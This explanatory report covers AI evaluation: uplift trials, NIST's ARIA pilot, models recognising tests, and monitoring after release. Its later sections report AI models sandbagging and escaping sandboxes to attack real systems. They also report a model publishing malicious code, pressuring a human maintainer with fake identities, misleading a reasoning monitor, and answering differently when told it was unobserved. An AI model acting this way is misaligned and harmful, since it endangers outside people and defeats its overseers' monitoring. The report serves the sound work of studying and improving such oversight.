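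### What the trial could have detected

Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core sequence. A trial with 75 people per group would have had a 90% chance, called its power, of detecting a difference that large. But the tasks were much harder than expected, and only nine of the 153 participants succeeded, too few to compare the two groups well.

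With five completions in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13, or 17%, to reach significance. Even if AI truly raised the rate to 17%, the chance of a significant result would have been only a little better than even, because the number of successes varies by luck in both groups. For 80% power, the true rate with AI would have had to be about 21% with the one-sided test that the trial used, or between 22% and 23% with an ordinary two-sided test. Both are more than three times the rate without AI. Hong and colleagues' own calculation is more optimistic, but still gives only 73% power if AI tripled the odds of success and 36% if AI doubled them.

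The trial found no significant difference, but this doesn't rule out uplift. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, the trial would have needed about 280 people in each group.

Hong and colleagues also analysed all five tasks together (the three core ones, plus handling a pipette and measuring RNA). They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% probability of any benefit. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the primary endpoint. But it is probably the best single estimate from the trial, and it suggests that a very large average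 effect is unlikely for these models and users.

Partial progress also suggests a modest benefit. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the group without AI got that far. The 21 results are weaker evidence than they would be if the steps were independent, because someone who never starts a task misses every step in it, so an early lead carries through to the later ones. People with AI also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner.

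### Why question sets had suggested more

By mid-2025, leading models were outscoring experts on tests of laboratory protocols and virology. Specialists and experienced forecasters surveyed by Hong and colleagues predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core sequence. Their predictions were closer to the actual results than the researchers' own assumption, but still far too high, especially for the AI group.

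One reason is that experts write the questions in such tests, with the right technical terms and the relevant facts. A novice has to work out what to ask and then judge the answer. In the DNA assembly task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with AI submitted their first order for materials sooner than people without it, but their orders were no more likely to be correct.

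Laboratory work also depends on skills that are hard to put into words, such as keeping a sample sterile or recognising unhealthy cells. Both the group with AI and the group without it rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it helped them less than they had believed, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

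Participants' lack of skill with the models may help explain the gap. Four in ten of those with AI never uploaded a photograph, for example. But people who used the models more didn't succeed at cell culture more often, so extra use alone doesn't seem to be enough. Hong and colleagues can't tell how much of the gap arises because question sets overstate a model's value to beginners and how much because participants lacked practice with the models.

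The trial's result can't be applied directly to a real attacker. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain any materials, which made the work easier than it would be for a lone amateur. But they had only eight weeks and no help from other people. The trial measured an average for novices, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it as an estimate of the worst case. This matters because developers often define their biological-risk thresholds by how much a model helps a lone amateur.

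### A trial that found a large effect

Some trials reach a clear result. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. They first released the work in June 2026 and later added a follow-up survey. The models they tested included some from 2026, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, so this evidence is newer than that from the biology trial.

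In the first three experiments, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation, and then rated the policy again. They were randomly assigned to talk with an AI persuader, a human persuader or, as a control, a chatbot that discussed something unrelated to politics. They were not told whether their partner was a person. The control conversations show how much ratings change just from chatting for a while and answering the same questions twice.

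| Human persuaders | Effect on agreement (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the policies themselves, were paid to prepare for about eight hours, and could win up to £1,000. AI beat every group by a statistically significant margin.

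Most of the table measures AI as a replacement for a person, not as a help to one. The coached debaters come closest to a test of uplift. They practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their effect rose by only 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the coaching may have done nothing. (It was also a comparison with their own earlier results, without a randomly chosen group that went uncoached.)

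The AI's lead probably came from its speed. It wrote about 294 words per reply with almost no delay, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Conversations with more factual claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

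The fourth experiment measured behaviour. After a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence, a difference of 14.7 pence (interval 11.3 to 18.1).

Hackenburg and colleagues describe the AI as more than three times as effective. The difference in pence is more reliable than this ratio, because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The canvassers were also typing to strangers, and they might do better speaking or meeting face to face. Giving away part of a £1 bonus is also easier than setting up a monthly payment.

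This experiment produced a clear answer and the laboratory trial didn't, partly because the AI's effect was large and partly because of the experiment's design. More than 2,500 people talked to the AI or a canvasser, and each provided an outcome between 0 and 100 pence after about ten minutes. The laboratory trial took eight weeks to get a yes or no from each of 153 people, and nearly all the answers were no.

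But a measurement taken soon after a conversation can miss what happens later. In September 2026, about four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, the researchers gave the same people another £1 and asked again. They no longer detected any effect on donations from either the AI or the canvassers. The AI's effect on political attitudes had also fallen, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who answered again, mostly about ten months later. This follow-up wasn't part of the registered plan, but it suggests that any lasting effect of one conversation is small.

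### NIST's pilot with spoilers, recipes and travel plans

NIST's ARIA programme (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) combines tests of an application with the experiences of people who use it. Five organizations submitted seven applications for the pilot, according to *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025, NIST AI 700-2).

The applications had to discuss a television series without spoilers, plan meals around dietary restrictions, or plan trips. These harmless subjects stood in for more serious ones. For instance, NIST (2025) used spoilers to represent private, proprietary or dangerous information, because in both cases the application must share some facts and withhold others.

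Testing had three levels. In model testing, NIST sent fixed prompts, such as a request for Fourth of July hamburgers suitable for a vegetarian. In red teaming, people tried to make the applications break their rules. In field testing, people used the applications to plan their own meal or trip, then completed a questionnaire with questions such as how likely they were to cook the meal. Trained annotators judged 508 of the resulting dialogues.

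NIST combined all this in what it calls a measurement tree. Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, explain the method. Every answer and judgement becomes a number from 0 to 10, where 10 is the highest risk. These numbers are the leaves of the tree, and each level above summarises the one below. The meal planner's results show how this works:

1. The annotators' scores for model testing on five questions were 9.00, 7.00, 5.33, 4.24 and 5.95. Their mean is 6.30, which is the score for model testing.
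2. For red teaming, the annotators' judgements averaged 3.74 and the red-teamers' own impressions 3.05. The mean of the two is 3.39.
3. For field testing, the corresponding figures were 3.56 and 2.03, with a mean of 2.80.
4. The score at the top is the highest of the three, 6.30.

Taking the maximum is cautious because a good result at one level can't offset a bad one at another. If NIST had used the mean at the top as well, the meal planner would have scored 4.16. Neither rule is wrong, but a reader who sees only the top number can't tell which rule produced it. The tree's main advantage over a single score is that it also shows the lower levels.

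The lower levels are more informative here than the total. People who used the meal planner were fairly content with it, but it did poorly on the fixed prompts. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have missed problems the annotators saw, that the application may handle isolated prompts badly, or that the prompts may not resemble real use. The last two seem quite likely, since one of the eight prompts is a complaint that the ingredients don't include cheese, which makes sense only as a reply to an earlier recipe. The high score also came from a small sample. The television application showed the opposite pattern, with its worst score, 4.29, in field testing.

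Greenberg and colleagues also report problems that recurred across the applications, including unnatural dialogue, broken rules and superfluous information. The finding on superfluous information is doubtful because the scores were nearly identical for three applications doing different tasks. They were 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42 in field testing, and all three were 4.69 in red teaming. Such close agreement looks more like a product of the scoring method than a fact about the applications. NIST also had only 65 annotations in the category that includes the question on superfluous information.

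The pilot left larger problems unresolved. The trees don't yet include a measure of uncertainty, so NIST doesn't use them to rank models. In 111 of 741 judgements (about 15%), annotators couldn't decide whether an application had broken its rules. NIST also chose which questions would count towards the final score only after testing had ended. In future, it plans to choose them while designing the questions, so that the annotators' questions match the testers' questionnaires.

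The field test was also much smaller than NIST had expected in *AI Evaluations* (2024), which described several thousand participants under "test or control conditions". The pilot's trees draw on 19 field testers, and NIST gave all of them an AI application to use. The results therefore can't show whether people plan better meals with the application than with a cookbook. In September 2026 NIST published a planning manual for organizations that want to run such evaluations, though its *ARIA Program Overview* rules out using the programme itself for oversight or certification.

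### Trials that outlast the models

The greatest practical weakness of human trials is how long they take. GPT-5 came out nearly three quarters of the way through the biology trial, and Claude Opus 4.1 reached participants four days before the end. Hong and colleagues gave both models to the AI group, which kept the trial up to date but meant that the group had different models in August than in June. They published their results in February 2026, six months after the last session. An outside evaluator who gets a model a few weeks before release wouldn't have time for even the laboratory sessions.

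A laboratory could reduce the delay by keeping a standing panel, with recruits, equipment and ethical approval ready before a new model arrives. Such a panel suits persuasion research better than biology. Hackenburg and colleagues let people return to discuss other policies and accounted for their earlier conversations in the analysis. But someone who has spent eight weeks growing cells is no longer a novice, so a biology panel would need new people each time.

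Repeating the same design also saves time. Hackenburg and colleagues tested six models between October 2025 and May 2026. For political persuasion, they kept the same platform and the same ten policies, so much of the preparation was already done when a new model appeared. Keller and colleagues, at the US testing centre, still consider reproducible methods for measuring uplift in realistic biology work an open problem. Reusing an old comparison group would be even faster, but people would no longer be randomly assigned to the groups being compared, and next year's volunteers may be better or worse at the task than this year's.

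A third possibility is to run the same cheap question set on every model, hold trials for only a few, and use the relationship between score and uplift to estimate uplift for the rest. So far the biology trial provides roughly one data point, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A second trial would let testers fit a line, but the line could stop predicting uplift as soon as models begin to help in a new way. For example, a model that watched through a phone camera and corrected a beginner's technique might provide far more uplift than an older model with the same score.

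## Whether a model behaves under test as it does elsewhere

Every test of behaviour assumes that the model behaves the same way under test as in real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes how this assumption can fail when a model infers that it is being evaluated and changes its response because of that. If a model recognises every test but still behaves as it would elsewhere, its results are sound.

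### A model that behaves well only in tests

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real uses but never when it recognises a test. Its developer runs 10,000 tests, the model recognises them all, and nothing goes wrong. For a service with 100 million daily uses, the rule of three then gives an upper bound of 30,000 failures a day, but the actual number is a million. Running another million tests that the model recognises would push the bound even further below the actual number, because the tests don't sample the conditions in which the model fails.

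A bigger sample helps if the model fails to recognize some of the tests as tests. The table assumes 10,000 tests and a model that misbehaves in 1% of the tests it mistakes for real use.

| Share of tests the model recognises | Tests it takes for real use | Expected failures | Chance of seeing no failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 99.9% | 10 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 99% | 100 | 1 | 37% |
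| 90% | 1,000 | 10 | less than 0.01% |

If the model recognises 90% of the tests, the developer will almost certainly find the problem, but she will measure a failure rate of about 0.1%, a tenth of the real one. To correct the figure, she would have to know how many of the tests the model recognised.

### How well models recognise tests

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues reported an early measurement of how well models recognize tests. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked leading models which were tests. They scored the answers by AUC, the chance that a rater gives a randomly chosen test a higher "this is a test" score than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people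 scored 0.92. Both did better on records of agents at work than on chats.

A model that distinguishes tests from real use with an AUC of 0.83 can still make many errors. If its scores for tests and for real use follow two bell curves of equal width, it could label 75% of tests correctly while also labelling 25% of real conversations as tests. A model that misbehaved whenever it judged a conversation to be real would then misbehave in a quarter of the tests. A more cautious model with the same AUC could misbehave only when it was nearly sure a conversation was real. It could treat 99% of tests as tests and still misbehave in about one real conversation in six.

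Testers can also count how often a model mentions, unprompted, that it may be under test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, reported that this rate rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run. These figures don't exactly measure how often the model recognised a test. A model can recognise a test without saying so, and Anthropic notes that evaluations in its Claude Mythos 5 system card show that models don't always write down everything they are thinking. A model can also suspect a test when there isn't one. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a UK AISI report, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) write that some models state that they are in a simulation even in real deployment.

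Models' ability to recognize tests has become a practical obstacle for UK AISI. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of one set of experiments because it identified the simulation too often for them to trust the results. They also found that newer Anthropic models are more aware than older ones that a test may concern their alignment, meaning whether they keep to their operators' intentions and limits.

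Agents can find more clues than chatbots can about whether they are being tested, because they can explore the system they run in. In April 2026, UK AISI put an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sandbox (a closed-off computer environment) on its research platform. Despite some initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

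### From recognition to changed behaviour

To find out whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, researchers have to vary whether the model thinks it is being tested while keeping the task the same. Apollo Research and OpenAI did this by altering models' written reasoning. They found that models took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, when the reasoning treated the situation as a test than when it didn't.

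Other researchers record the model's activations (the numbers that its layers pass to one another) while it reads material known to come from either tests or real use. They then look for a weighted sum of those numbers, called a linear probe, that separates the two groups. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* found a probe that worked in every model it studied, with an AUC above 0.7. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) examined 35 models and reported AUCs of up to 0.86 on one dataset. The probes typically worked best on a layer just under halfway through the network.

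A probe's success shows that the information is present, not that the model uses it. Test questions also tend to be tidier than real ones, so a probe could score well by detecting tidy writing rather than "this is a test".

Steering gives better evidence of cause than probing does. The researcher adds the direction that the probe found to the model's activations, or subtracts it, while the model runs. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that this can change how often models mention being under evaluation. It also reports results for Olmo, a family of open models with published versions from each stage of training. The signal was present after the first stage, when a model only learns to predict text. It grew during the next stage, fine-tuning on example answers, and then levelled off, but the effects of steering kept growing at every stage. The later stages therefore seem to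 have strengthened the link between the signal and the output more than the signal itself.

The link between a model's internal signal that it is being tested and its behaviour can be weak. In the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* found that only a strong push to the models' activations, spread over several layers, changed their behaviour. A developer could still turn the signal down before release and repeat the safety tests. If misbehaviour rose, the original results were probably too favourable. But a strong push can damage a model in other ways, so the developer should compare its effect with that of an equally strong push in a random direction.

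A model that recognizes a test could also distort the measurement of its capabilities by sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. UK AISI used an auditing game to evaluate ten ways of detecting this. One team prepared the models, and another tried to identify the ones that were sandbagging. UK AISI concluded that testers could not yet reliably tell which models were sandbagging.

### Three sets of tests that reached real systems

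In the two-state example, a model behaves better when it recognises a test. In cyber tests, a model may instead behave worse, because attacking a simulated company harms nobody. A model that mistakes a real company for a simulated one can therefore do damage, and in 2026 several tests reached real systems.

In July, OpenAI agents escaped an internal cyber evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* separates this case from others that summer because the agents escaped an isolated environment through a previously unknown software flaw, not through a connection left open by mistake. According to METR, the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the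 evaluation's scoring program worked. This suggests that they were well aware of being in a test and that this awareness helped motivate the attack.

Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three outside organizations. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in a partner's set-up had left them connected. Anthropic had found the three cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. It later found a fourth, from January, in a set of transcripts that the first scan had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

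The three models in the original disclosure treated their surroundings differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed it was permitted because it had the same name as the fictional one. An internal research model tested whether its internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was using a replica. It stopped when it realised the mistake, though in most of Anthropic's replays it carried on. Mythos 5, a restricted model, kept writing that it was in a simulation while it published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed.

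Anthropic first attributed the attacks to the models' belief that their targets were part of the exercise. In its fuller assessment, published in September, it withdrew that explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements. It changed its view mainly because separate copies of Mythos 5, shown each piece of evidence on its own, judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems, while the model had clearly labelled about 1% that way during the incident. Since the model could evidently interpret the evidence, Anthropic concluded that its reasoning was biased towards continuing the task. The model also became less likely to admit possible harm as it went on. It acknowledged a possible effect on real systems in up to 88% of its answers to follow-up questions shortly after it settled on its plan, but in almost none by the time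 it published the package.

According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute deliberately gave seven models internet access during a cyber evaluation, because a human attacker would have it, and ran the test 122 times. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst sequence, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no resulting harm.

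Both of Sol's actions occurred in one run, so Mythos 5 acted out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21%. That figure is a poor estimate of how often it would do so elsewhere. UK AISI had set up some of the runs wrongly, which led the agent to think that no permitted solution existed, and hadn't told the agents to stay off outside systems. The runs also weren't independent, because later agents found and used accounts and instructions that an earlier one had left online. UK AISI said in August that its evidence about the agents' beliefs was mixed.

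### Replaying the attacks with better evidence

Both organizations then replayed the attacks. In a replay, a tester takes the record of the original run, changes its description of the model's surroundings and lets the model continue from there. Another AI model simulates the computer's responses so that nothing reaches a real system. The tester can also pause the run and ask the model whether its next step would harm anyone. UK AISI edited the model's summary of its earlier work.

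The table gives results for Mythos 5. Anthropic's concern the malicious package and UK AISI's concern the open-source project.

| Change to the record | Tester | What Mythos 5 did |
|---|---|---|
| Signs that the system was real | Anthropic | Wrote that it might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but went on acting outside its limits about as often as before |
| A plain statement that the server was live on the public internet | Anthropic | Never uploaded the package by the original route |
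| A reminder of the permitted targets, just before the next step | Anthropic | Stopped in 90% of replays |
| The same reminder, three turns earlier | Anthropic | Stopped in 40% |
| Sixteen edits indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider | Järviniemi and colleagues | Attacked in every replay |
| The same edits and an explicit instruction not to attack | Järviniemi and colleagues | Attacked in 3 of 25 |

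The fifth row is the most worrying. After only about four of those edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but the evidence that changed its answers didn't change its actions. If a mistaken belief had been the whole cause, correcting it should have stopped the attack.

These rates show how often Mythos 5 continues an attack, not how often it starts one, because UK AISI's replays begin after the model had already prepared the attack. The two reminder rows suggest that the starting point matters a lot, since an instruction the model had mostly obeyed became less effective after a few turns of its own activity. The rate in the last row is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 31%.

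The starting point also affects comparisons between models. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of Anthropic's own replays of the UK AISI incident, while three other models did so in 0–13%. But Järviniemi and colleagues found that five other models, from both Anthropic and OpenAI, frequently attacked in situations where they said that doing so would cause real harm, so Mythos 5 may be less of an exception than the replays suggest. The wording of the question also mattered. When the testers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap between what models said and what they did in just three models.

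The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. Some of this may be progress, but Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that part of the improvement came from Opus 5.5 noting more often that it might be in an alignment test, which generally leads models to hold back. Its clean record is therefore weaker evidence about real use than the other models' failures are.

### What a simulated rate predicts

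UK AISI drew on these incidents to test GPT-6 Astra before release. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (UK AISI, 2026) describes a fully simulated evaluation in which the model had to solve a cyber task with OpenAI's cyber filters off. The testers watched for supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that other people will install. Astra completed one in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). When UK AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the task to listed local systems, Astra still occasionally attacked other systems.

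UK AISI modelled its scenarios on past failures, and the public version of Astra has filters meant to block this behaviour, so 29.2% is not an estimate of the chance that Astra will attack somebody during an ordinary job. The test's automated replies may also have raised the rate. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and was told to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval, whereas a human supervisor would probably have refused.

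The more basic problem is that the overall rate mixes two kinds of run:

overall rate = s × a + (1 − s) × b

Here s is the share of runs that the model takes to be simulated, a is its attack rate in those runs, and b is its attack rate in the runs it takes to be real. A developer mostly wants to know b. If the overall attack rate were 29.2%, b could be anywhere from 0 to 58% when s is 50%, and anywhere from 0 to 100% when s is 80%. Testers can sort the runs by what the model wrote about its surroundings, but those statements don't reliably show what it had recognised.

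The same difficulty affects the comparison with Sol. Astra may be more willing to attack, or it may more often identify the simulation and conclude that attacking is harmless. Anthropic faced this problem when it recreated the Mythos 5 package incident in simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 about 30% of the time. The two newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying the results to the real world.

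Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such misbehaviour as important evidence anyway, because Mythos 5 gave the same justification when its targets were real people, and often supported it badly. For instance, it inferred that a project's maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file for AI coding assistants, which many human programmers also use. Every clearly invalid justification the testers found was for concluding that the situation was simulated, never that it was real. The recommendation seems right to the extent that a model which behaves well only when it thinks the consequences are real has to judge correctly every time whether they are. But it doesn't make the 29.2% a forecast. The simulations show that Astra can behave this way without being asked, which was worth knowing before its release, but UK AISI says only that it is possible the model could attempt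 the same outside a simulation.

### Realism and containment

The more a test resembles real use, the more testers can learn from it about real use, but the more harm the model can do during it. UK AISI's July evaluation was realistic because it used the real internet, which also meant that Mythos 5 tried to deceive real people. Cutting off internet access protects outsiders but gives the model another clue that it is being tested. It can also lead testers to underestimate the model's ability, since real attackers look things up and download tools.

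UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after the incident and resumed most of its testing at the start of October. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists the changes it made before resuming: tighter control of internet access, which now has to be justified each time, monitoring of evaluations while they run, and a review of how it designs tests and their environments. The institute also added checks that a task can be solved by the intended route, because impossible tasks seem to push models towards forbidden routes.

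On 16 October, three US bodies (CAISSI, a security centre at the National Security Agency, and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA) issued ten voluntary practices for organizations that train and test highly capable agents. The Vanguard USA reports that the practices cover what the agencies call control incidents, in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that break their operator's limits. Before a test, operators should give agents only the access their task requires, restrict network traffic to a list of approved destinations, and have people and AI systems attack the controls. During the test, they should watch for agents that exceed their limits, for example by planting decoys that only an escaped agent would touch. Afterwards, they should preserve the model and its environment for investigators and check that the monitors and shutdown mechanisms work before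 restarting anything. The agencies also ask operators to share details of incidents and near misses with the government and, where appropriate, with the public.

These practices are mainly for containment. They don't make a test harder to recognise, though some don't necessarily make it easier. Many companies, for example, restrict their own servers' traffic to approved destinations, so an agent that meets such a restriction learns little about whether it is being tested.

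Containment also has to work when testers make mistakes. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* describes a later UK AISI test on Zero Energy, a new cyber range that imitates a company network with no deliberately planted way in. A set-up error gave the models more access to the simulated network than UK AISI had intended. This time the internet was off, so the error affected only how the score should be interpreted. GPT-6.2 Astra completed the range in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that ran to the end, but both started from an easier position than planned.

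Testers can make tests more realistic without an open connection by replaying records of real work, as in the experiments on Mythos 5, or by building tests from real conversations. A developer can also let its own staff use a new model under close monitoring. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most concerning behaviours of Claude Mythos Preview emerged only during such use, after a 24-hour alignment review. It also notes that Anthropic found long tasks on a network hard to test in a short period. But staff who use a model for real work also expose real systems to it, so this approach needs the same containment as a test.

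### Reading the model's reasoning and activations

If a model's behavior in a test may not reflect its behavior elsewhere, testers can look for more evidence in what it writes before it acts and in its internal activity.

The best reason to read a model's reasoning is that it has already revealed things that scores could not. Mythos 5 wrote that a website's protection "smells like the REAL internet", and one step later concluded that it was fairly confident it was in a simulation. A pass mark or an attack rate would not have shown that it had considered the right answer and dismissed it. Readers can also see what the reasoning leaves out. In the replays where models attacked, they wrote about possible harm to real people or systems in only 11–57% of cases, depending on the model.

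The case against relying on a model's written reasoning is that it can be incomplete or misleading. Models often leave cheating out of their reasoning. More troublingly, the reasoning can mislead a monitor, as it did in the Mythos 5 incident. Anthropic tested whether an AI monitor that reads reasoning after the fact would have caught its three main incidents. The monitor caught two but missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's written claim that the environment was simulated. Anthropic's live monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, did catch the behaviour reliably.

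Asking the model questions is no more dependable. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers under ordinary conditions and in 27% when the question included a promise that its operators would not read the reply. At least some of its answers therefore depended on the audience as well as the evidence.

Despite the problems with written reasoning and follow-up answers, Anthropic trusts them more than evidence from activations, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. Activations have the possible advantage that a model doesn't compose them for a reader, and Anthropic used two tools to examine them. One produces a paragraph describing what a set of activations seems to represent, and the other measures how closely they resemble the activations that usually come before a given word. The first tool's descriptions can include invented details, and the second gives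 only single words, but Anthropic treats agreement between them as meaningful evidence. The tools showed little about Mythos 5 except that, in some cases, its statements may have been more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it.

Replays are arguably the best of the available evidence, because they don't depend on the model's description of itself. In a replay, a tester changes one fact and sees whether the model's behaviour changes. Written reasoning is most useful when it counts against the model, as when a model writes that an attack would hurt a real person and then attacks. If the model writes nothing suspicious, the tester learns little. She would learn even less if the developer had trained it to stop mentioning tests, since it would mention them less often whether or not it still recognised them.

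## What monitoring after release adds, and how well tests had predicted it

After release, testers no longer have to guess what people will ask a model. They also have less reason to worry that it will recognise a test, because most of its conversations are real. Post-deployment monitoring, which means collecting evidence about a system while people use it, can reveal failures that no tester thought to look for. It also lets developers check their tests by comparing the tests' predictions with what happened. Staff at the US testing centre list the accuracy of such predictions as an unsolved problem in AI measurement, and only a few studies have tried to measure it.

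### How monitoring differs from testing

| | Testing before release | Monitoring after release |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the inputs | Testers | Users, including attackers |
| Control and repetition | Testers can fix the conditions and repeat a task | Conditions keep changing, though a developer can compare random groups of users |
| Number of cases | Usually hundreds or thousands | Up to many millions a day |
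| The right answer | Often known in advance | Often unknown, or known only much later |
| Who has the data | Whoever runs the test | Mostly the developer and the businesses that use the model |
| Preventing harm | The developer can still hold the model back | Some harm may already have happened |

The right answer is harder to establish after release than in a test. GPQA-Diamond questions come with an answer key, but when a customer asks the appliance shop's assistant about her kettle, somebody has to look up the warranty to check the reply. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) cites research which found that such checks are often late, expensive or impossible.

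Different organizations also hold different parts of the data. The developer may have a record of the conversation but not know whether the customer got a new kettle. The shop knows about the kettle but can't examine the model. An outside researcher usually has neither kind of information.

### Five ways to collect the evidence

The simplest method is sampled review, in which people read a random selection of conversations. If the shop's staff read 200 chats a week and the assistant gives wrong advice in 5% of them, they will see about ten cases. At that pace, they would see a failure that occurs once in 100,000 chats about once every ten years.

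Automated classifiers, often language models themselves, can check every conversation for signs of a particular problem, and some are fast enough to block a reply before the user sees it. They mostly detect problems that someone has specified in advance, and they raise false alarms.

Incident reports from users, staff and journalists can reveal a problem that nobody had defined, but they are a poor guide to how common it is, because nobody knows how many cases went unreported. The OECD, the Partnership on AI and MIT each run a public incident database. According to Rao and colleagues, each has its own criteria, and one expert they consulted complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. If reports double, the models may be failing more often, or journalists may have become more interested.

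In a staged release, the developer first gives the new version to a small group of users. This limits the damage from a fault. If 1% of users have the new version, a fault that would have affected 100 million people affects only a million. If the developer chooses the group at random, it can also compare the group with everyone else, as in a randomised trial. Developers call this an A/B test. But the developer has to choose an outcome to compare, such as how often people click a thumbs-up button, and that outcome may not reflect what matters.

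Finally, researchers can run a field study, following how people use a system at work or at home. For example, they could ask the shop's customers why they still phoned after a chat, and would soon hear about the warranties. Field studies are slow, though. One of the experts told NIST that an organization can take months to approve even studies that are exempt from the usual rules on human subjects.

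In several of these methods, a person or program reads private conversations. Anthropic's Clio tool reduces the intrusion by reporting patterns across many conversations instead of individual ones. This provides less detail, and Clio can't establish what a user intended by a request.

### A hundred false alarms for each real case

Suppose a classifier catches 99% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless ones. Suppose also that the harm occurs once in 100,000 conversations and that the service has 100 million conversations a day. (These figures are invented.)

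| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 990 | 99,999 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 99,899,001 |

Although very accurate by ordinary standards, the classifier raises about 100 false alarms for each real case because harmless conversations so heavily outnumber harmful ones. If each flag took one minute to check, the developer would need about 210 people working eight-hour days.

False alarms also hide trends. If the harm became twice as common, the classifier would flag about 1,980 real cases instead of 990, but the total number of flags would rise by only about 1%. A developer watching the total would probably mistake the increase for ordinary variation.

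A second, more careful classifier could check the flagged conversations. If it kept 95% of the real cases and only 1% of the false alarms, about 940 real cases and 1,000 false ones would remain, few enough for people to read. This optimistically assumes that the second classifier doesn't make the same mistakes as the first, even though every harmless conversation it checks is one that the first misclassified as harmful.

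The harm from false alarms depends on what the developer does with a flag. If the classifier only blocks the reply, it interrupts one harmless conversation in 1,000, which is annoying but may be acceptable if it also stops 99% of the harmful ones. If the developer closes the account or calls the police, it would be wrong roughly 99 times out of 100.

### What practitioners told NIST

NIST AI 800-4, by Rao and colleagues, was published in March 2026 and draws on three online workshops that the US testing centre held in April and May 2025. One had 33 attendees from federal agencies, another 26 outside experts, and the third 157 people from NIST's AI Consortium.

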